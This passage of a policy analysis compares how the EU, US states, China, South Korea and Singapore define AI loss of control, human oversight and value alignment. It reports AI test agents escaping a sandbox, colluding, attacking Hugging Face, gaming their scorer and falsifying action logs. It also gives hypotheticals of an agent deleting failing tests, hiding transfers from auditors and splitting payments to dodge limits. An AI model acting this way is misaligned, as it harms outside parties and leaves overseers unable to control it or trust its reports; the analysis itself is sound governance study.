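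The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the earlier wording with California's two definitions, almost word for word. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are the same, as are the four kinds of incident. New York's findings refer only to "catastrophic risks", not to loss of control, so a court interpreting that phrase would have even less guidance than one in California.

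Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect in January 2027. It uses the same thresholds and incidents as California's law and also leaves loss of control undefined. It adds a duty to hire independent auditors, but its definitions closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

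Because the definition is shared, companies don't have to classify the same event in three ways, but any gap in California's wording now exists in all three laws. The first serious test came ten days after Pritzker signed, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

### Places without a legal definition

Britain, Singapore and India have no general AI statute, and so no definition of loss of control in such a law. A British government discussion paper before the 2023 Bletchley meeting did describe the idea. It covered both people handing important decisions to AI systems and AI systems actively reducing human control, and acknowledged that experts disagreed about the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the problem but is not a regulator. It provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose definition does not bind British developers.

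South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it defines terms such as "high-impact AI" and "generative AI" but not loss of control. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and monitor for safety incidents. These general duties could cover loss of control, but the Act leaves that decision to developers and the ministry.

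Singapore's January 2026 guidance on agents advises organisations to limit what agents can do and to keep people accountable for them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* does define loss of control, but it is a research agenda. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments (the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general). Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The companies could do both without agreeing on a definition of loss of control. The government may have to address the definition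 in its minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027.

### How the definitions compare

| Definition | Ability or event | Harm | Intent | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: loss of control | An ability people might lose | Potential harm is enough | Not needed | "Humans" in general |
| Three states: catastrophic risk from evading control | A possible future event | Potential harm, above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Unclear | Developer or user |
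| Three states: incident involving loss of control | An event | Actual death or injury | Not needed | Not specified |
| Three states: incident involving deception | An event | Potential harm, if the event shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably needed | Developer |
| New York's original safety incident | An event | Potential harm, with evidence of increased risk | Not needed | User, for unrequested behaviour |

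The state laws are least clear about intent. An agent that keeps running because of a software fault is out of control, but it would be odd to call this "evading" anyone, and a company could argue that evasion requires a purpose on the model's part. The deception item raises the same problem more sharply because it covers techniques that a model uses "to subvert" controls. A prosecutor would have to show what the techniques were for, perhaps from the model's written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how it reached its decision.

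When the developer and the user are different companies, it matters whose control the rules protect. Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to move money between accounts, and the model hides some of the transfers from the bank's auditors. The model has deceived its user, but the deception item protects only the developer's controls and monitoring. The EU's broad reference to "humans" would also cover the bank.

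That breadth is a weakness. If thieves stole a model and ran it on their own servers, the developer would have lost control completely, but the case would not obviously count as loss of control under the Code, because humans could still direct, modify and shut down the model. The Code and the state laws sensibly deal with stolen weights separately, but the example shows that "human control" means little until someone specifies which humans. China's framework has the same weakness.

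### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safety filters for the tests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its testing.

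Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were mistakenly impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scoring worked, although early accounts, including KQED's, had said that they were trying to get the answers.

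The investigation was independent but narrow. It covered about a week of activity and excluded OpenAI's safeguards. There was too much material for the investigators to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Under the EU Code, the intrusion is strong evidence that the models carried a risk of loss of control. OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably, and several of the Code's listed sources of risk were present, including misalignment with human intent and collusion between AI systems. It is less certain that people actually lost control. OpenAI could presumably have shut down the agents at any time, so if losing control means losing all three abilities, it did not lose control. But a company that doesn't know its agents are attacking someone has no reason to stop them, so it is hard to call its ability to shut them down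 reliable.

A developer might not need to settle this question before reporting such an event in Europe. The Code's categories of serious incident do not mention loss of control, but they include serious cybersecurity breaches, with cyberattacks as an example. It might also not matter that one of the models was unreleased, because METR's template quotes EU guidelines under which a model's life cycle starts with its main training run.

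The agents' conduct fits the American laws' definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the intrusion itself was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Of the four items that define a critical safety incident, only the one on deception could apply, since the other three require actual harm.

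In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of this item and found doubt about all of them. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The investigators' August report supplied some of the missing evidence. Agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. Yet in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They usually tried to deceive the scoring software. None of the three laws specifies whether deceiving a developer's software counts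 as deceiving the developer. It probably should, at least where the software helps the developer monitor its models. Otherwise a company could avoid the law by automating its oversight.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion applies only to the deception item, so KQED and Mission Local overstate it when they treat it as covering incidents during safety evaluations generally. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability in a confined setting, so Arnold and Llerena seem right that the exclusion arguably does not apply.

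The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most capability improvements increase the possible consequences of an AI system's actions, and that this incident was far from causing mass casualties. The METR evidence somewhat strengthens the case for increased risk. By pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so an assessment of one agent in isolation would have understated the danger. Still, a company could reasonably argue that this does not materially increase the risk of a disaster that kills dozens of people.

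California agreed with the company on this question, at least for reporting. Jonathan Snow, a senior official in the governor's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The METR report, which contains the main public evidence about deception, appeared 16 days later. The state still sued OpenAI later over its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). New York and Illinois would face the same difficulty with a similar incident once their laws take effect.

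New York's original wording would probably have covered the intrusion, because the agents did something no user had requested and the controls meant to isolate them had failed. The remaining question would have been whether this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which is easier to show than harm itself. The legislature replaced the original wording less than four months before the attack.

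### Too vague or speculative for law

Critics of these rules object that nobody knows exactly what loss of control means. A company can't comply with a duty if it can't tell when the duty applies, and a regulator might use a vague term to punish whatever it dislikes. Hochul made this kind of complaint about specificity. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want more incidents reported, call "loss of control" and "deception" hard to define and prove.

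A critic quoted by Common Dreams said that the phrase "loss of human control" leads people to confuse autonomy with faulty reward functions, the scoring rules that steer a model's training. On this view, OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score on a task that the company had assigned them and designed badly. METR's findings partly support this, since many of the tasks were impossible and the agents focused heavily on the scorer.

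But a badly specified goal is one of the main ways people could lose control of an AI system. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old location was also doing what its training had rewarded. If hundreds of agents attack another company to improve their scores, it matters little to that company whether the cause was autonomy or bad engineering. The objection has little force against the EU definition, which depends on what people can still do, but it is more serious for the deception item in the state laws, where a model's purpose may decide the case.

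Critics have also objected that the danger is imaginary. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind Senate Bill 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Some technology executives called them science fiction. If these critics were right, companies would be paying to prevent something that might never happen, under definitions written before anyone had seen a real case. Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, warning in his veto message, quoted by KQED, that a law focused on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

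Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) says that people often dismissed warnings of such an incident as hypothetical or alarmist. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the intrusion had proved the critics wrong and that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered it. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in saying so. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued for federal regulation.

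Wiener is partly right, because the risk that agents will escape a developer's confinement and attack outsiders is no longer speculative, particularly since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after the Hugging Face intrusion. That intrusion is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because Hugging Face stopped it and the damage was limited. There is now a strong case for reporting escapes, but the case for costly precautions against a global loss of control still depends on predictions about more capable models.

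Vagueness alone is a poor reason to keep a concept out of law, because courts make standards such as "reasonable care" more precise as they decide cases. But cases about loss of control need evidence, and companies hold most of it. Arnold and Llerena call this a chicken-and-egg problem. If an incident has caused none of the harm listed in the laws, a developer must report it only if it both involved deception and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an incident meets these two conditions until they have the report.

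Arnold and Llerena propose that loss of control and deception should be enough to trigger a report but not necessary for one. Companies would also report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or that exposed security failures. Under all three state laws an incident report can be short, so a broad definition would place little burden on companies. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. The same reasoning would favor a narrow definition for a duty to withdraw a model, because a mistaken classification could be very expensive.

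A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reply, since too many reports could bury the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies combine less urgent incidents into periodic reports.

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower solution, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed wording would cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording doesn't rely on the concept of control and would be fairly easy to apply. It would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that took over only OpenAI's own research systems,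 even though the developer would have lost control of them more directly.

New York may be able to clarify the term sooner. Its amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the department could explain what counts as loss of control without a new statute. SB 53 gives California's emergency office much narrower rulemaking power, which concerns the recognition of equivalent federal reporting rules.

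## What human control requires of developers, operators and users

To keep control of an AI system, someone has to be able to see what it is doing, overrule it and switch it off. The company that develops the system has to make this possible, and the organisation that operates it has to appoint people who can do it. The EU's AI Act sets out both duties in detail, but legislators have postponed them until at least December 2027. South Korea's duties took effect in January 2026 and fall mainly on the companies that develop and sell AI. China and Singapore have issued guidance on AI agents, which take too many actions for people to approve each one. All four approaches rely on people noticing a system's mistakes, which experiments suggest they often fail to do.

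### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or grade exams. It doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, so an agent that writes software would usually fall outside it. Under the text consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, before selling a system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or both. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

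The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too readily (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

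Suppose a bank uses a system that recommends whether to grant loans. If the system performs poorly for self-employed applicants, the developer should tell the bank before it starts using the system. When the system recommends refusing a self-employed plumber, the loan officer needs to see which factors counted against the plumber and have the power to grant the loan anyway. If refusals suddenly double, the officer should be able to stop the system. A safe state here might mean that applications wait for a human decision instead of being refused automatically. A safe state is harder to design for a moving vehicle, because cutting the power can cause an accident.

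The developer cannot do all this alone. Under Article 26, the operator (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who spots the mistake but needs a manager's permission to depart from the recommendation lacks authority, while one whose bonus depends on processing 80 applications a day may have authority but lacks support.

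The five abilities offer limited legal protection. The provider has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about any particular system. A provider could also supply a clear manual and a working stop button to overseers who never use either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs. Article 14 requires only that people can remain aware of this tendency, and they can be aware of it and still overtrust the outputs.

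A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a railway station against a watchlist. The operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer copies the first, the rate rises back to one in ten. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of these systems, so the extra check may be missing where a false match could lead to an arrest.

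These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, a bank that gives its loan officers no way to override the system does not breach Article 14. It may still breach EU data protection law, which since 2018 has given people a right to human intervention in many significant decisions that a computer makes alone.

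### South Korea's gap between seller and operator

South Korea's AI Basic Act contains a shorter version of the duty. A company that supplies high-impact AI must provide "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision", according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The company must also give a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind them, which a supervisor would need in order to judge whether to intervene. The high-impact areas include energy, medical devices, hiring and loan reviews. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists student assessment.

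The Act does not list abilities as Article 14 does. Ministry guidelines partly fill the gap with standards for when people should step in, methods for doing so (including error detection and an emergency stop), regular inspections and training. But these duties fall on companies that develop or sell AI. The guidelines treat an organisation that only uses AI, such as a hospital or an employer, as a "user" whom the law protects.

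Suppose a retailer buys a hiring system from a start-up and uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU's rules, the retailer would have to appoint a competent person with authority to overrule the system. Under the Korean guidelines, the start-up has to provide for human supervision, and the retailer is the protected party. Even if the start-up builds an override button, it can't make the retailer's managers use it, and the applicant has little direct protection.

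In several areas, including hiring, the guidelines also count only fully automated systems as high-impact. The ministry has said that few existing uses qualify, apart from self-driving cars that need no human driver in the conditions for which they were designed. This approach has some logic, because a person who carefully reviews each decision reduces the risk. But it can also exempt a hiring system from the duties when the person reviewing each decision approves whatever the system recommends. The government's AI strategy committee has asked the ministry to amend the law so that it protects people affected by AI and divides duties more clearly between developers, sellers and operators.

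### Which of an agent's actions need approval

A hiring system makes one recommendation per applicant, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a single task. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found a "human oversight paradox", in which duties of human control conflict with the autonomous nature of the systems. The conflict is real, but "paradox" overstates it, because a company can let an agent read files freely and still require approval before it deletes one.

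China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines distinguish between decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Even when an agent acts by itself, users should keep the right to know and the "ultimate decision-making authority", and the agent must not exceed what they have authorised. The guidelines are more specific about who decides than China's 2025 framework, which reserved final decisions for "humans" in general.

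The guidelines don't say which decisions belong in which group. An AI travel agent might compare flights by itself, ask before it buys a ticket, and leave the choice of destination to the user. The user can easily keep final authority over a refundable ticket by cancelling it, but has little authority over an email that the agent has already sent. Users can keep final authority over irreversible actions only if the agent asks first, so developers following the guidelines would have to put such actions in the authorisation group.

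The guidelines call for improving the ability to detect when an agent misbehaves, intervene, block the behaviour and recover from it. The Straits Times describes this as an obligation on developers, but the Chinese text, which Sinocism sets beside an English translation, refers to improving the capability (提升……能力) without specifying whose. The four abilities appear in a passage on technical foundations, which calls for developing security tools such as anomaly detection. A developer that couldn't stop its own agent would fall short of this goal but would not obviously break a rule.

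The list is still useful because a company has to discover a problem before it can block it, and blocking an agent's next payment does not recover the last one. Recovery requires records of what the agent did and, ideally, actions that the company can reverse. Article 14's only equivalent of recovery is the power to reverse an output.

Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts think Americans exaggerate the danger of agents escaping control, because people can set hard limits on agents' computing, credit and access, and can shut them down. This argument is plausible for a credit ceiling that a bank enforces on its own computers. It became less convincing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

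Singapore's guidance is the most practical of the four texts. The digital ministry (MDDI) announced it at Davos in January as advice for organisations that deploy agents, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it after comments from more than 60 companies. The revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) states that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so it advises organisations to choose checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. These should cover high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare; irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making payments; and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a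 certain amount.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, because an approver probably won't read pages of raw logs. For a complicated plan, letting the approver edit it may work better than asking for a yes or no. For risky actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so an approver shouldn't accept an action just because the agent's justification looks sensible.

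One of IMDA's case studies, on Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, shows how much such a design leaves to judgement. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. Permanent permission saves the user from approving the same harmless command repeatedly, but a later command may resemble the approved one and do something extra. CodeBuddy is supposed to ask again if a command looks suspicious, so the user's control depends partly on how well the software recognises such commands.

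### An agent that pays invoices

IMDA describes several levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. A numerical example makes their costs easier to compare. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to make 2,000 supplier payments a day, 100 of them above €10,000. The large payments average €40,000 and the rest average €1,000, so the agent moves €5.9 million a day. One payment in 200 is wrong, whatever its size, so the agent makes ten wrong payments a day, worth €29,500 in total.

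In an illustrative case, a reviewer needs three minutes to check a payment against the order and the delivery note, and so can check 120 payments in a working day with six hours of checking. The reviewer notices eight out of every ten errors. A company could substitute its own figures.

The manufacturer could have people approve every payment, or only those above €10,000. It could also let payments go ahead unless a reviewer vetoes them, and use monitoring software to flag 20 payments a day for a closer look. Assume that these 20 include half of the wrong payments, by number and by value.

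| Arrangement | Checks per day | Hours of checking | Reviewers needed | Wrong payments stopped, out of 10 | Money saved, out of €29,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every payment | 2,000 | 100 | 17 | 8 | €23,600 |
| Approval above €10,000 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 | €16,000 |
| Monitoring with a veto | 20 | 1 | 1, on call | 4 | €11,800 |

The €10,000 limit stops only about two wrong payments a week, but it saves more money than the alerts do, because the reviewer sees the 5% of payments that make up 68% of the total value. The alerts stop more errors, but most of them are small. One reviewer could just about check both the 100 large payments and about 19 flagged small ones, which would save €19,800, more than four-fifths of what 17 reviewers save.

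In theory, having people review every payment saves the most money, but only if they stay attentive. Each of the 17 reviewers would see an error less than once a day, and a bored reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time. If boredom cut the share of errors they notice from 80% to below about 54%, they would save less money than one attentive person checking the large payments. One reviewer doing the whole job would have less than 11 seconds per payment.

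IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean that they are approving actions without checking them. The rate is hard to interpret alone, because even a careful reviewer of every payment would reject only 0.4% of them here, and an inattentive reviewer's rate would look similar. Response times, which IMDA also recommends tracking, are more informative. A reviewer who approves a payment in ten seconds when the check takes three minutes is probably not doing the check.

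A veto requires time as well as staff. Instant transfers in the euro area must arrive within ten seconds, so a reviewer who needs three minutes can't veto one unless the company holds each payment before sending it. If the reviewer is ill, payments wait under an approval rule but go out under a veto, because silence counts as consent. IMDA recommends denying actions by default if nobody can reach the human supervisor, which would delay some payments to suppliers but keep the safeguard.

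An agent told to pay suppliers quickly might get around the limit by splitting a €24,000 payment into three of €8,000, which go through faster. The company could prevent this by applying the limit to the total each supplier receives in a week. It should also enforce the limit in the payment system, where the agent can't ignore it. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers such built-in controls to written instructions about what not to do.

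The strictest law, the EU AI Act, would probably not apply to this agent, because paying suppliers is not on its list of high-risk uses. It isn't among South Korea's high-impact areas either. If the agent decided who gets a loan, Article 14 of the EU Act would cover it from December 2027. The Chinese and Singaporean texts cover payments agents, but only as guidance.

### Whether overseers catch errors

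The assumption that reviewers notice eight errors out of ten may be generous. Doubts about human oversight predate the current rules. In 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies also gave agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a human was supposedly there to catch the mistakes.

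A conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describes a later test of the idea by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and was followed by interviews and workshops. Participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair and others with recommendations from a discriminatory one. If oversight worked as intended, people would have rejected the discriminatory advice more often than the fair advice.

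In hiring and lending scenarios, overseers were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not it was programmed for fairness, according to the Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) of *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The fair AI did reduce gender bias in the final decisions, but the professionals' own biases still influenced them. The reduction therefore came from the AI's design, and the overseers added little.

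In an earlier account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the later summary, although it sounds like the opposite of automation bias. People who mostly rely on their own judgement will follow fair and unfair advice about equally often, whenever it happens to agree with them. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. A warning about relying too much on AI would therefore not have addressed much of the problem.

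The experiment was a hard test of oversight because discrimination is difficult to see in a single case. A manager who receives a recommendation to hire one man over one woman can't tell whether the system favours men in general, which would show only across many decisions. The study suggests that organisations should look for discrimination in the overall results rather than rely on individual reviewers to notice it. It doesn't prove that a reviewer would miss an error visible in a single case, such as a payment to the wrong bank account.

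*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a smaller trial, which tested mistakes that an expert could recognise. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o available. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Their average accuracy was 73%, against 85% for the other doctors. The trial was small and used written cases, but its result is discouraging for a rule that relies on training and awareness, since these doctors had more of both than most overseers will.

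The European professionals in one experiment stuck to their own prejudices, while the doctors in the other gave too much weight to the AI. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI might help the doctors, but it would make the European professionals less likely to accept advice from an AI that was fairer than they were. An operator therefore has to find out whether its own staff tend to rely on AI too little or too much.

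IMDA's guidance partly addresses this. It recommends tracking rejections and response times, looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', teaching overseers how agents commonly fail, and making sure they know the subject. An employee who can't write software, for instance, isn't qualified to approve an agent's code. Green's proposal was more demanding. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what evidence would prove it.

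### Whether oversight shifts the blame

If human overseers often miss errors, requiring one may protect the company more than the public. The overseer may take the blame when the system fails, which shields the company and its technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

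The standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. That is too little time for anyone to take over. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

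The driver had some control, since someone watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber decided how the car would warn its driver and how long one person had to monitor a car that usually needed no help. People are known to lose concentration in such conditions. Similarly, the manufacturer that gives its only reviewer 11 seconds per payment makes careful checking impossible, even though the reviewer's name is on every approval.

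Defenders of oversight can answer that the law already forbids such sham oversight. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and support as well as competence, so an overseer who cannot realistically intervene is evidence that the operator broke the rules. This answer is good in principle, but the duty is not yet in force, and someone would have to prove that a particular workload was too heavy.

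Organisations can also divide responsibility by role. IMDA advises giving leaders responsibility for an agent's permitted uses and limits, product teams for testing and monitoring it, and security teams for protecting it. Employees who use the agent's output are responsible for using it properly. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore uses an application to draft sections of internal reports. Staff have to check each draft, but a "use case owner" remains accountable for the application's responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. If a bad draft gets through, PwC can ask whether the staff were careless or the owner gave them too little time.

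Removing the overseer would not solve the problem either. The plumber whom the bank's system turned down would have nobody to appeal to, and nobody at the bank would have both the facts and the power to make an exception. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against token oversight than against oversight in general. After an accident, fair investigators would check whether the overseer had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. If not, responsibility should lie with whoever designed the overseer's job.

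### Military uses

Civilian rules such as the AI Act exclude military systems, for which governments have made narrower promises. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to agree on because the decision is extremely rare and neither country wants to leave it to a machine. The statement includes no means of verification and doesn't rule out AI in the warning systems that inform the decision. A president with a few minutes to judge whether an AI's warning of an attack is correct would formally have full control, but would depend even more on the machine than the doctors in the Pakistani trial did.

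For other weapons, the main US policy is a Defense Department directive, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the type of target and the length of the mission, and then let the weapon select individual targets. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. The weapon should also break off an attack, or request operator input, if it can't finish within the intended time and area. In September 2026 China's deputy representative to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation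 and an arms race, according to The Straits Times.

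## How value alignment enters the frameworks

Because overseers miss many mistakes, governments also want AI systems that are less likely to work against people. Their frameworks call this value alignment, which can mean either that a system does what its developers and operators intend or that its output agrees with the values of a government or a society.

A system can be aligned with its users' intentions but not with official values, or the reverse. Suppose a publisher asks a chatbot for a frank history of a banned protest movement, and it writes an accurate one. The chatbot has done what the publisher intended, but it has violated official values in the country that banned the movement. Now suppose a software company's agent answers every political question as the authorities would like, but when the company tells it to repair a program that fails its tests, it deletes the tests. This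 agent conforms to official values, but the company can't rely on it. Alignment with users' intentions therefore bears more directly on human control.

Some developers already draw a similar distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from OpenAI's safety framework that separates "instruction alignment" from "value alignment". Instruction alignment means that a model consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones, while value alignment means that it applies human values in new situations without any instructions. OpenAI's idea of value alignment concerns avoiding harm, so it also differs from conformity with a government's list of values.

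### Both meanings in China's framework

As Jiang reports, the appendix on trustworthy AI in version 2.0 calls for value alignment as well as human control. Version 3.0's list of risks has two entries on alignment, which use different Chinese terms.

The first entry, on unreliable safety mechanisms, refers to "safety alignment" (安全对齐). TC260 warns that if developers do too little of it during training, a model cannot effectively internalise (内化) safety rules. This is a demanding standard, because a model that had internalised a rule against taking unauthorised permissions would follow it even in situations its developers never thought of, while a model that had only learned from examples might not. The entry is close to the first meaning of alignment, and the framework's warning about models that evade safeguards describes what can happen when this kind of alignment fails.

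The same entry criticises closed models because their developers alone design the safety rules and users cannot adjust them. A hospital, for instance, might need frank answers about lethal drug doses that a general chatbot would refuse to give. TC260 therefore seems to accept that one set of rules will not suit everyone, though the entry doesn't specify how much users should be able to change.

The second entry concerns training data and refers to "alignment of values" (价值观对齐). According to TC260, false or biased data can harm this alignment, making a model's decisions and output less accurate and credible. In the worst case, the model produces illegal information. Alignment here mostly concerns the content a model generates, and the law determines which content is unacceptable.

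Training data can unintentionally distort a model's values. A language model learns by predicting text, so if thousands of forum posts describe older workers as slow, it may rank older applicants lower. TC260 also warns about the people who label data. Developers often train a model to prefer the answers that human raters prefer, so the instructions given to raters in practice describe the values the model should learn. If those instructions are incomplete, or the raters lack the skill they need, training can amplify a bias.

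The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, describes the usual remedies in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026). It advises developers to choose lawful, high-quality data for the main training, so that the model learns the difference between safe and dangerous behaviour instead of memorising surface rules. Developers can then train the model further on a small set of exemplary answers to safety questions. They can also show it pairs of good and bad answers, or score several of its answers to the same question and reinforce the best.

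At each of these steps, someone has to decide which answer is better. The methods work the same way whether the developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb or to avoid a political subject. An engineer may use the same software, and even the same batch of training examples, for both. This is one reason the two meanings are so easily confused.

### A pass mark for acceptable answers

China has turned the second meaning into something companies can measure. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards administration issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

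The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. But China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. A company preparing for that assessment has good reason to follow the standard.

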